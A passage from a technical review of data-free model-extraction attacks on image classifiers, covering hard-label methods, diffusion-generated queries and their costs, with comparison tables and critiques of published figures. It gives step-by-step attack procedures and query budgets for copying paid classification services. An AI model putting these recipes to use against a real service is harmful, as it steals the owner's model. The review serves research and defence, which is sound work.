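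1. Choose a target class. Draw 30 random lists, turn each into an image, and send the images to the victim.
2. Score each list by $\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$, where $\hat y$ is the victim's output and $y$ gives the target class a probability of 1. Lower scores are better.
3. Keep the ten best lists. Replace the rest with 20 copies of these, each altered with random noise, and test the new images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a score falls below 0.02, or for at most ten rounds. An image that the victim gives 90% for the target class and 10% for one other class scores exactly 0.02.
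5. Train the substitute on the best image, using the victim's probabilities as the label.

The search needs only the victim's outputs, but it can take many queries. Each training image takes between 30 and 230 queries if the attacker doesn't retest the ten surviving lists, so making 50,000 images, as many as in CIFAR-10's training set, would take between 1.5 million and 11.5 million. Bărbălău and colleagues deliberately ignored the number of queries and aimed only for accuracy.

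They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% task accuracy, using generators trained on different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100. The table compares their copies with those from Knockoff Nets, which sent the CIFAR-100 images directly, and DeGAN, a distillation method that uses the victim's gradients.

| CIFAR-100 classes available | Knockoff Nets | DeGAN | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|---|
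| 90 | 74.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 59.5% | 69.9% |

The search helped most when the attacker had few kinds of images. *VidModEx* (2025) describes evolutionary methods like this one as much less accurate than earlier attacks. Black-Box Ripper's best copy had 96% relative accuracy, close to MAZE's 97% on CIFAR-10, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Black-Box Ripper's victim was considerably weaker.

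The generator's training images can be very different from the victim's. With a generator trained on celebrity faces, Bărbălău and colleagues copied a classifier that identified ten monkey species with 77.4% accuracy. The copy reached 69.4%, compared with 57.3% without the search. With a generator trained on cats and dogs, the search turned a picture of a dog into one that the victim classified as a bald uakari, a red-faced monkey, with 99.98% confidence. The picture still didn't look much like a monkey, but it had the right texture and a red stain where the dog's snout had been.

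## Attacks that see only the label, 2021 to 2024

MAZE and DFME need a victim that returns probabilities. Both attacks estimate the victim's gradient by moving an image by 0.001 in a random direction and measuring how the victim's output changes. Almost any such move changes the probabilities, but it can change the label only if the image lies within 0.001 of a decision boundary. With labels alone, the estimated gradient is therefore zero for nearly every image. When a move does cross a boundary, the estimate is far too large. If the attacker treats a label as a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, the disagreement between victim and clone can change by up to 2, and dividing by 0.001 gives a slope of up to 2,000.

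DFME's method of recovering logits fails too, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, gave DFME a different loss so that it could run on hard labels. With 20 million queries, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.4%, compared with 88.1% on soft labels. Switching from soft to hard labels lowered its accuracy from 85.2% to 48.9% on clothing images, but only from 95.3% to 93.9% on house numbers. DFME probably still learned something because half of its generator's gradient comes from the substitute, which the attacker owns.

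### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The first data-free method for hard labels replaced the missing probabilities with distances. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, reasoned that if a small change turns a picture of a cat into a "dog", the victim would have given "dog" a fairly high probability. For an image $x$ that the victim labels $m$, the method finds the distance to each other class $n$ as follows:

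1. Take an image that the victim labels $n$, and repeatedly halve the line between it and $x$ until only a point on the boundary is left.
2. Take tiny steps from that point in 200 random directions, and note which ones give the label $n$. Averaging the directions, with a minus sign for those that don't, shows which way the boundary faces.
3. Use this direction to move to a boundary point closer to $x$, and repeat step 2 until the distance $r_n$ stops shrinking or the queries run out.

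Step 2 resembles the estimate that fails in MAZE and DFME, but it works here because small steps from a boundary often change the label.

The distances then become logits $a$, with nearer classes getting higher values:

$$a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{R^2}\;\;(n\neq m), \qquad a_m = \frac{1}{R}, \qquad R=\sum_{i\neq m}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

Suppose a cat picture is at distance 1 from the boundary with "dog" and 4 from the boundary with "truck". Then $R$ is 1.25, and the logits are 0.8 for cat, 0.64 for dog and 0.16 for truck. At the temperature Wang used, 0.3, the softmax turns these into 59%, 34% and 7%. Doubling both distances changes the probabilities to 74%, 25% and 1%, because a picture further from the boundaries is more clearly a cat.

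These reconstructed probabilities work well when the real training images are available. A student trained on them reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 77.8% it reached with the teacher's actual probabilities.

When no real images are available, Wang starts from random noise and pushes each image away from its nearest decision boundary. Wang reasons that training separates the classes as widely as possible, so real training images should lie further from the boundaries than noise does. On handwritten digits, the noise gradually turned into recognisable numerals. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on 80,000 such images reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 79.3% for the teacher and 13.5% for a student trained on plain noise.

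Wang's method is too expensive to use as an attack on a paid service. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) put the number of queries at 4 billion, which would cost $4.8 million at Clarifai's 2023 price. Wang presented the method as a way to compress models and expected it to be hard to apply to large data sets.

### Leaving the victim out of the generator's training

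Sanyal and colleagues cut the number of queries to 8 million. In their attack, DFMS-HL, the victim only labels finished images, and the generator learns from two models that the attacker owns. One is the substitute. The other is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from a set of stand-in images, known as proxy data. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\ln\big(1-A(G(z))\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_j \bar s_j\ln\bar s_j ,$$

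where $A$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is from the proxy set, and $\bar s_j$ is the average probability that the substitute gives class $j$ over a batch. The first term rewards images that pass for proxy data. The second is Chen and colleagues' balance term, with the substitute in place of the teacher.

The proxy data can be very crude. One set contained 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on plain backgrounds. With these, the substitute reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.6% for the victim. With photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to the victim's, it reached 92.1%. The latter figure is higher than DFME's with soft labels and 20 million queries, but this attack's generator had learned from real photographs.

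The size of the shapes had a large effect. Against a slightly weaker victim, large shapes alone gave 80.3%, small shapes alone gave 56.3%, and a mixture gave 85.9%. Sanyal and colleagues could measure this on CIFAR-10's test images, but an attacker without real images would have no test set and would have to guess which shapes to use.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same few images. It is common when a generator trains against a discriminator, because repeating one convincing image can be enough to fool the discriminator.

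Mode collapse does more harm when the victim returns only labels, because the substitute then learns nothing about any class that the generator leaves out. When the victim returns probabilities, the substitute can still learn something about a class it has no examples of, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s.

Before Sanyal and colleagues added the balance term, their generator made very few images for three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The term evened out the classes and raised the substitute's accuracy by about 6 points. When they stopped updating the discriminator, the images degenerated and the substitute's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.1% against a victim with an older architecture.

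The balance term has two weaknesses. It relies on the substitute's opinion of each image, which is worth little early in training. It also can't detect repetition within a class, since ten images, one per class, would satisfy it perfectly if the generator made nothing else. SCME, the 2023 attack by Liu and colleagues, addresses the second weakness with a further term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \ln\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big),$$

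where $z_i$ is the substitute's internal description of image $i$ and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two descriptions are. The term falls as the images in a batch become less alike, whatever their classes. SCME also blends random pairs of images before sending them, because a mixture of two classes is more likely to lie near a boundary.

Liu and colleagues evaluated their attack, SCME, by transferability rather than accuracy, measuring how often images altered using the substitute fooled the victim. With 100,000 hard-label queries on CIFAR-10, these images succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. SCME succeeded only 14.8% of the time when the goal was to make the victim choose a particular wrong class.

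### Two substitutes in place of the victim

Two attacks published in 2023, DisGUIDE and Beetham and colleagues' Dual Student, look for the substitute's mistakes, which DFMS-HL's generator is not trained to do. They train two substitutes and search for images on which the two disagree. The search doesn't use the victim, so it works the same way with hard labels as with soft ones.

Beetham and colleagues justify it with the triangle inequality. For substitutes $S_1$ and $S_2$ and victim $T$,

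$$\|S_1(x)-S_2(x)\| \;\le\; \|S_1(x)-T(x)\| + \|S_2(x)-T(x)\| .$$

A large left side therefore means that at least one substitute is far from the victim, but a small left side doesn't mean that both are close. If the victim labels an image "cat" and both substitutes give "dog" a probability of 1, the left side is zero and the generator isn't rewarded for making similar images. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that DisGUIDE could get stuck this way, though it didn't in their experiments.

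Beetham and colleagues also compared the gradients with those computed from the victim's weights. Using two substitutes gave a closer match than DFME's estimate, with both kinds of label.

Dual Student reached 78.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million hard-label queries, while DisGUIDE reached 87.9% with 8 million. On CIFAR-100, Dual Student reached 9.8% and DisGUIDE reached 58.7%, again with fewer queries. Unlike Dual Student, DisGUIDE uses the balance term and retrains on stored answers. Beetham and colleagues found that Dual Student's generator repeatedly neglected the same CIFAR-100 classes across runs, and suggested adding a balance term. The balance term probably explains much of the gap between the two attacks, though they also differ in other settings and nobody has tested this directly.

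Combining the two ideas also helped. Beetham and colleagues reran DFMS-HL and got 79.6% on CIFAR-10, about 5 points below the published result. They then used the finished copy as one of their two substitutes and spent another million queries, which raised its accuracy to 85.1%.

A copy can be useful for reconnaissance even when it is less accurate. In one test with very small pixel changes (3/255), images altered using the hard-label Dual Student copy fooled the victim 62% of the time, compared with 55% for images altered using a network trained on the victim's own training data.

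### Attempts to cut the budget

*IDEAL* (2022) trains the generator only through the substitute and then sends each generated image to the victim once, aiming to use far fewer than 8 million queries. It trains the generator to produce images that the substitute already classifies confidently. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that such images make it hard for the substitute to learn the victim's behaviour. They train their generator to produce images that are close to the victim's decision boundaries and evenly spread among the classes.

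IDEAL's published query counts are also too low. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *CaBaGE* that IDEAL's code sends the victim shifted and mirrored versions of each image but counts them as one query. Each image has two versions on most data sets, but 162 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (9 vertical positions × 9 horizontal positions × 2 orientations). A stated budget of 250,000 could therefore cover up to 40.5 million different images. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the extra versions and reran IDEAL on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, its copies reached 20% to 26%.

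Their own attack, CaBaGE, builds on DisGUIDE and changes three things:

- Eight generators each make an eighth of every batch, so if one collapses, the others can still supply different images.
- The generators make 1,000 candidates, and the attacker sends the victim only 250. These are spread as evenly as possible over the classes, with preference for images on which the substitutes disagree most.
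- Stored answers go into a separate memory for each class. When a memory is full, the attacker tends to discard the images that the substitutes find easiest.

With DisGUIDE's query budgets, CaBaGE raised hard-label accuracy from 87.9% to 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.7% to 64.5% on CIFAR-100. Only the CIFAR-100 gain exceeded the margin of error. CaBaGE's agreement with the victim models was 91.0% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100.

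Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that all three changes improve accuracy, but their results only partly support this. Adding candidate selection to the other two changes raised accuracy in 8 of 17 settings and lowered it in 9. The evidence for using eight generators is stronger, particularly on the tasks with the most classes.

None of these attacks made a good copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier with few queries. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE reached 26.0% against one victim and 33.4% against another. Pal and colleagues had used about an eighth as many queries. They sent 30,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, also receiving only hard labels, and their copy agreed with it on 78.4% of test images. The victims and measures differ, but not enough to explain so wide a gap.

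*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) presents a label-only attack on models trained to resist adversarial examples. The attack is meant to copy that resistance as well as the model's accuracy.

### Which results can be compared

Each result below comes from the original paper, except Wang's query count, which comes from Sanyal and colleagues. The soft-label rows show how much the results depend on the form of the output.

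| Attack | Victim | Output | Proxy data | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Hard | None | 4 billion | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Hard | Drawn shapes | 8 million | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Hard | 40 CIFAR-100 classes | 8 million | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| Dual Student | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 20 million | 95.5% | 78.7% |
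| Dual Student | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Soft | None | 20 million | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 8 million | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 8 million | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Hard | Drawn shapes | 10 million | 78.5% | 43.6% |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Hard | CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 78.5% | 72.8% |
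| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Hard | None | 10 million | 77.7% | 62.0% |
| Dual Student | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 20 million | 78.0% | 9.8% |
| DisGUIDE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 10 million | 77.5% | 58.7% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Hard | None | 10 million | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| CaBaGE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Soft | None | 10 million | 77.5% | 76.0% |

DisGUIDE and CaBaGE can be compared fairly on both tasks because they used the same ResNet-34 victims and the same budgets. If anything, CaBaGE's setting was harder, because its attacker didn't know how many classes the victim had and added each one to the substitute when it first appeared. Beetham and colleagues had already tried this setting on CIFAR-10, where it lowered Dual Student's accuracy from 78.7% to 75.0%, although Rosenthal and colleagues describe the setting as new.

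DisGUIDE also compares reasonably well with DFMS-HL when the proxy data is drawn shapes. DisGUIDE's scores are for its two substitutes voting together, but individually, the substitutes averaged 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 60.6% on CIFAR-100. The rows with real photographs as proxy data belong in a separate comparison because those attackers started with more. Wang's victim was much weaker than the others, but Sanyal and colleagues ran DFMS-HL with drawn shapes against a similar one and reached 67.0% with one five-hundredth of the queries.

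The best evidence of how much an attack loses when it sees only labels comes from attacks tested both with and without the victim's probabilities, using the same victim and query budget. Without the probabilities, the stolen model's accuracy fell by 12.6 points for Dual Student on CIFAR-10 and by 11.5 points for CaBaGE on CIFAR-100.

### More classes and larger images

Almost all of these experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, with 10 to 100 classes. Rosenthal and colleagues used larger images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 images, and from 12 classes of ImageNet. The costs below use Clarifai's 2023 price.

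| Victim | Queries | Cost | Victim's accuracy | CaBaGE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ImageNet classes, AlexNet | 250,000 | $300 | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| 12 ImageNet classes, VGG-16 | 250,000 | $300 | 78.5% | 37.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 2 million | $2,400 | 59.3% | 15.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2 million | $2,400 | 42.0% | 12.0% |

All four copies beat guessing by a wide margin, but none would be a useful replacement for its victim.

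The number of classes seems to be a bigger obstacle than the size of the images. CIFAR-100's images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, yet the copies made by DFMS-HL, Dual Student, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE were all much less accurate on CIFAR-100. With the same budget and the same type of network, CaBaGE did better on the 12 ImageNet classes than on CIFAR-10, where it reached 33.4%, even though the ImageNet images are larger. Image size probably matters less because these attacks no longer estimate a gradient pixel by pixel. More classes mean fewer examples of each for the same budget, and more classes that the generator can fail to cover. Two million queries spread evenly over Tiny ImageNet would give 10,000 images per class, while 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10 give 25,000 per class, which was still far too few.

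Rosenthal and colleagues say that they and their predecessors used the same kinds of image task so that they could compare results, and that nobody knows how well the attacks would work on other kinds of data or on victims trained on unbalanced classes. An attacker would also have to choose learning rates and other settings without a test set to check them on. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) observe in *MisGUIDE* that a large share of the generated images look unlike anything in the victim's training data, which may make them easy to spot.

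## Pre-trained image and text generators as the source of queries, 2023 to 2026

MAZE, DFME and their successors needed so many queries largely because their generators started with random weights. Such a generator produces noise at first, and the attacker pays for the victim's answers while the generator slowly improves. By 2023, anyone could download a text-to-image model that already made convincing pictures of dogs and trucks.

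Most of these generators are diffusion models. Their developers add noise to captioned pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt. Most of the attacks below use Stable Diffusion, a public model of this kind, and follow the same basic method:

1. List the victim's classes.
2. Put each class name into a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and generate images.
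3. Send some or all of the images to the victim.
4. Train the substitute on the images and the victim's answers.

Only step 3 uses queries. The generator stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's gradient. Black-Box Ripper also used a fixed generator, but it took no prompts, so the attacker had to use queries to search for images of each class. The first attack on LoRA adapters also uses pre-trained generators.

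### Getting more from a few answers

Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, tried to use as few queries as possible, and believe they were the first to steal models with diffusion images. To attack CIFAR-10 classifiers, they generated 5,000 images per class. A budget of 40 queries leaves almost all of these without an answer, so their method makes use of the unanswered images too:

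1. Run the images through the current substitute, and use its internal features to find the centre of each class.
2. Send the victim equal numbers of images from each class, favouring those near the centre. An image at distance $\Delta$ from its nearest centre gets the weight $\exp(-\Delta/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is a constant, so the attacker rarely sends unusual images, which the victim is more likely to mislabel.
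3. Train the substitute on the answers.
4. Give every other image a provisional label, based on the answers for the five most similar images that the victim has labelled.
5. Discard images whose provisional label contradicts the class in their prompt (about 2%), and train on the rest.

They usually go through these steps three times, using a third of the budget each time. The table shows agreement with an AlexNet victim that returned soft labels.

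| Queries | Training on answered images only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| 40 | 27.7% | 40.9% |
| 160 | 36.3% | 46.0% |
| 640 | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| 2,560 | 47.7% | 49.4% |
| 40,960 | 66.3% | 67.8% |

The full method helps most with a few dozen queries. With 2,560 or more, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. All the substitutes started from weights trained on Tiny ImageNet, so even the one trained with ten queries had already learned from real photographs.

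Hondru and Ionescu also trained a substitute without querying the victim, using the class named in each prompt as the label. They conclude that queries are necessary because this substitute did much worse, but in most of their comparisons it had far fewer images to train on. With 4,096 images per class, it reached 52.7% agreement, compared with 54.1% for the full method with 640 queries, so the victim's answers added little in that comparison.

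### A good classifier before the first query

The same problem affects a more accurate attack. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 Stable Diffusion images for each task and first trained the substitute using the classes in the prompts as labels. They then randomly sampled an equal number of images from each class, sent each image to the victim once, and trained the substitute further on the victim's hard labels.

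With 5,000 queries, the substitute reached 81.5% task accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.9% for the victim. DisGUIDE reached 12.6% with the same budget, barely better than guessing. However, the substitute had already reached 80.6% before the first query. The 5,000 answers added about one point, and 200,000 answers raised the score to 87.9%. (The paper's text also gives 87% for 5,000 queries, which conflicts with its main results table.)

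Someone with no access to the victim could therefore have built nearly the same classifier. Task accuracy doesn't distinguish between what a substitute learned from the victim and what it learned from the generator. Agreement with the victim on the images it gets wrong would be a better test. The distinction matters most for the smallest query budgets. Shi and colleagues report 73.6% accuracy on ten kinds of bird with 30 queries, and three answers from the victim per class can't have contributed much to that accuracy.

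The victim's answers helped more on other tests. On CIFAR-100, 150,000 hard labels raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 soft labels gave 88.8% accuracy, about seven percentage points more than the same number of hard labels.

Training on generated images also made adversarial examples more effective. After 150,000 hard-label queries, they fooled the CIFAR-10 victim 70.8% of the time, against 55.4% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. The success rate peaked within the first five passes of the initial training and then declined, even as the substitute's accuracy kept rising.

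### Prompts without class names

Class names make poor prompts for some victim models. EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, has classes such as "AnnualCrop" and "SeaLake", and neither name indicates that the picture should show the ground from above. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has one real image of each class and doesn't use class names.

Their attack uses a second public model that converts both text and images into lists of numbers, so that the attacker can measure how well a prompt matches an image. For each class $c$, it works as follows:

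1. Start with a random prompt of 16 words or word fragments. Adjust it to match the real image and a generated image that the victim assigned to $c$, and not to match a generated image that the victim assigned to another class. (The first prompts use only the real image.)
2. Generate ten images from the prompt and send them to the victim. The share that it assigns to $c$ is the prompt's score.
3. Keep the set of three images behind the best prompt. Make new sets by mixing the images from high-scoring ones and sometimes swapping in others at random.
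4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then train the substitute on all the images and answers.

For an image $x$, step 1 minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} 1-\cos(I(x),T(p)) & \text{if the victim assigns } x \text{ to } c,\\ \max\big(0,\cos(I(x),T(p))\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $I(x)$ and $T(p)$ are the numbers for the image and the prompt $p$.

In one test, the real image for the class "person" also showed a prominent dog. The first prompt was mostly gibberish but included "beagle" and "collie", and the victim assigned none of the resulting images to "person". After the attack used one of those images as a counterexample, the next prompt had no dog words, and the victim assigned all of its images to "person".

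The table shows task accuracy with 500 hard-label queries per class. The last column gives the result for an attacker who sends the victim's own training images.

| Victim's task | Victim | Class-name prompts | Stealix | Victim's training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.2% | 51.2% | 65.9% | 95.6% |
| Main object in a photograph (PASCAL VOC) | 82.7% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
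| Objects in six visual styles (DomainNet) | 83.9% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 27.4% | 49.6% | 76.7% |

On PASCAL VOC, Stealix beat the victim's own training images because the victim had only about 73 per class. On the satellite images, Zhuang and colleagues also gave a vision-language model the real image and the class name and had it write prompts. These included phrases such as "aerial view", but the copy reached only 55.2%.

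On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues' attack scored 32 points higher than Stealix with the same number of hard-label queries and the same victim and substitute architectures. Without the initial training on 200,000 images, its score fell to 47.9%, close to Stealix's. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from that training, which relies on class names. The 47.9% came from plain class-name prompts, which suggests that such prompts can do better than the 27.4% in the table.

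Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a widely downloaded classifier, trained on private data, that labels images safe or unsafe for work. A copy made with 1,000 queries scored 73.0% on 200 test images, and the victim scored 92.0%. Their claim that this effectively replicates the victim is too strong, because guessing scores 50% on a two-class task. A copy trained on images from class-name prompts did no better than guessing, because those prompts failed to produce unsafe images.

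### Searching for images that confuse the victim

*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches directly for useful images instead of prompts. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture, called a latent, and then decodes it into pixels. DiMEx looks for the latent $z$ whose decoded image produces the highest entropy in the victim's answer. Pal and colleagues had applied the same measure of uncertainty to the substitute's answers instead.

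A latent contains 16,384 numbers (4 × 64 × 64), too many to search efficiently, so the attacker searches over a much shorter list $\theta$ and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $A$ to get the latent $z=A\theta$. The attacker uses a statistical model to predict the entropy for untried values of $\theta$ and choose which to try next. For each chosen latent, the attacker sends the victim images generated from several slightly altered versions, so that the substitute can learn how small changes to the latent affect the victim's answers.

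On house numbers (SVHN), DiMEx reached 52.1% agreement with 2,000 hard-label queries, compared with 45.2% for Knockoff Nets and 35.6% for DFME. With 100,000 queries, DFME was ahead, at 94.1% to DiMEx's 92.4%. DiMEx still led on CIFAR-100 with that many queries, but it lost to at least one earlier attack on each of the other four tasks.

There are reasons to doubt these figures. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so the entropy is zero for every image and the search has nothing to maximise. The method as described therefore needs soft labels, yet the headline result is for hard labels. The results for DFME are also surprisingly good. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard-label queries, while Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million soft-label queries to reach 85% accuracy. The victims here started from ImageNet weights, which may have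 made them easier to copy, but it's doubtful that this explains a hundredfold difference. (The paper also proposes a defence against its own attack.)

### Are generated images necessary?

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) got better results with real photographs. Their attack, E3, takes photographs from ImageNet and favours classes whose names resemble the victim's. A language model converts each name into a vector, and ImageNet class $i$ gets the score

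$$\text{similarity}_i = \sum_j \cos\big(E(O_i),\,E(T_j)\big),$$

where $O_i$ is its name, $T_j$ is the name of the victim's class $j$, and $E$ gives the vector for a name. Classes with higher scores supply more photographs.

The attacker trains the substitute mostly on shrunken crops of the photographs, then finishes at full size. The attacker also softens the victim's probabilities with a very high temperature. Zhu and colleagues present this as new in model extraction, but Jagielski and colleagues did it in 2019.

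With 100,000 soft-label queries, E3 reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.0% for the victim, and 72.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.3%. Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% on CIFAR-10 for DFME with 20 million queries, so E3 was about six points better with 1/200 as many queries. The E3 study measured only 40.6% for DFME with the same 20 million queries, so its gap of more than 50 points overstates E3's advantage.

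Matching class names made little difference. Random ImageNet photographs gave a score only 0.37 points lower, so the photographs themselves, the soft labels and the training routine must account for nearly all of E3's success.

The next table compares attacks on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-34 victims and ResNet-18 substitutes. DiMEx's scores are agreement, and the others are task accuracy.

| Attack | Images | Output | Queries | Score |
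|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | None | 0 | 80.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Hard | 5,000 | 81.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Soft | 5,000 | 88.8% |
| Stealix | Stable Diffusion | Hard | 5,000 | 49.6% |
| DiMEx | Stable Diffusion | Soft | 100,000 | 88.5% |
| E3 | ImageNet photographs | Soft | 100,000 | 94.0% |

CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for real photographs because ImageNet contains so many animals and vehicles. Direct comparisons are mixed. Hondru and Ionescu found that CIFAR-100 photographs beat their Stable Diffusion images on CIFAR-10 at budgets of roughly 32 to 1,024 queries per class, but lost at higher budgets. Generated images are more clearly useful when the attacker can't find suitable photographs. In *Is Synthetic Data From Diffusion Models Ready for Knowledge Distillation?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) report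 that a student trained on 1.8 million photographs of places reached 55.7% on ImageNet, while a student of the same design trained on 1.28 million generated images of ImageNet's classes reached 72.4%.

### Where generated images fall short

Li and colleagues also tested how much the student depends on the teacher's answers. They generated 200,000 images of ImageNet's classes with DiT, a diffusion model that takes a class instead of a text prompt. A ResNet-18 student reached 57.2% accuracy when it trained on the teacher's soft labels, but only 42.4% when its labels were the classes used to generate the images. Generated images differ from real photographs, and the teacher's answers make up for some of the difference.

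With longer training, using more images also raised accuracy, from 61.6% with 200,000 images to 68.3% with 1.28 million, close to the teacher's 69.8%. Labelling that many images would cost an attacker about $1,500 at Clarifai's 2023 price.

The most realistic images were not the best for training. A diffusion model predicts the noise to remove both with the class or prompt $c$ and without it, and a guidance factor $s$ exaggerates the difference:

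$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x,c)-\epsilon(x)\big).$$

Raising $s$ makes images look more realistic and more typical of their class. Students reached 54.9% with $s=1$, 57.0% with $s=2$ and 54.6% with $s=4$. Strong guidance probably makes the images in a class too similar. Zhuang and colleagues used a factor of 9 with Stable Diffusion, which may be one reason class-name prompts did so badly in their tests.

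Stronger teachers can also be harder to copy with generated images. A ResNet-18 student reached 57.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher but 54.2% with a more accurate ResNet-34 teacher. An attacker can't switch to a weaker teacher, as someone compressing a model can, because the teacher is the victim model.

A specialised classifier can sometimes be copied without images of its classes. Li and colleagues copied a classifier for 102 kinds of flower using images of ImageNet's classes, which they say do not overlap with the flower classes. The student reached 85.4%, compared with 87.9% for the teacher. As in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the 3s left out, soft labels can carry information about classes that aren't in the pictures.

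The satellite and unsafe-image tests suggest that unusual kinds of pictures are the bigger difficulty. Facial expressions may be another example. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, Hondru and Ionescu's generated faces scored 173.5 and their food pictures scored 30.6. Their attack still beat the four earlier attacks they tested on facial expressions. Zhuang and colleagues warn that medical images are difficult when the diffusion model covers little of the field.

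### Queries written by language models

The same method can be applied to text. To copy a classifier of film reviews, an attacker can ask a language model for positive, negative and mixed reviews, send them to the victim and train a substitute on the victim's answers. Researchers have published much less evidence on this for text than for images. The 2024 survey *On Protecting the Data Privacy of Large Language Models (LLMs)* still uses Krishna and colleagues' random-word attack as its example of copying text models.

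Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that fluent text would reduce the number of queries needed, since real sentences worked much better than random words when few queries were allowed. A language model could also help balance the classes, because an attacker can ask it for sentence pairs of each class. Krishna and colleagues had to find a way to build pairs themselves that gave a good mix of labels.

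As with images, a substitute can score well without learning much from the victim. A capable language model can often classify the reviews it writes, so the attacker could train an accurate classifier on its labels without querying the victim. The victim's answers matter most where its labels differ from the language model's, for instance when a company has its own rules for sorting complaints. A test of such an attack should include, for comparison, a substitute trained only on the language model's labels.

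### What "data-free" means

Researchers use the term "data-free" for attacks with different requirements. Oliynyk and colleagues apply it when the substitute trains on no real data. Stealix does not qualify under this definition because its substitute also trains on the one real image per class. Hondru and Ionescu's attack is borderline because the substitute's starting weights came from training on real photographs. Zhu and colleagues call E3 data-free even though it sends 100,000 real photographs, because they use the term to mean only that the attacker has no images from the victim's distribution. Thesia and Suthar also exclude real images that resemble the victim's data, but allow a generator trained on such images.

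None of these definitions counts the generator's own training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on a very large set of captioned web images, including many of dogs and trucks. The overlap is even clearer for DiT, which was trained on ImageNet, the dataset Li and colleagues used to test their student models. DFME's generator, by contrast, learned only from the victim's answers and the substitute model. The difference between DFME's 20 million queries and the 5,000 used by Shi and colleagues therefore largely reflects the benefit of a pre-trained generator.

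Most of these attackers also need to know the classes. Hondru and Ionescu, Shi and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues use the class names, while Zhuang and colleagues need an example of each class. CaBaGE needs neither names nor examples. Class names are easy to get when a service returns them in readable form with its answers. If it returns internal codes, the attacker has to work out what they mean before writing a prompt.

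## Defences against synthetic queries, 2019 to 2026

The owner of a classifier sees every query and controls every answer, so most defences monitor the queries or change the answers. Others make queries more expensive or help the owner recognise a stolen copy.

### Watching the queries

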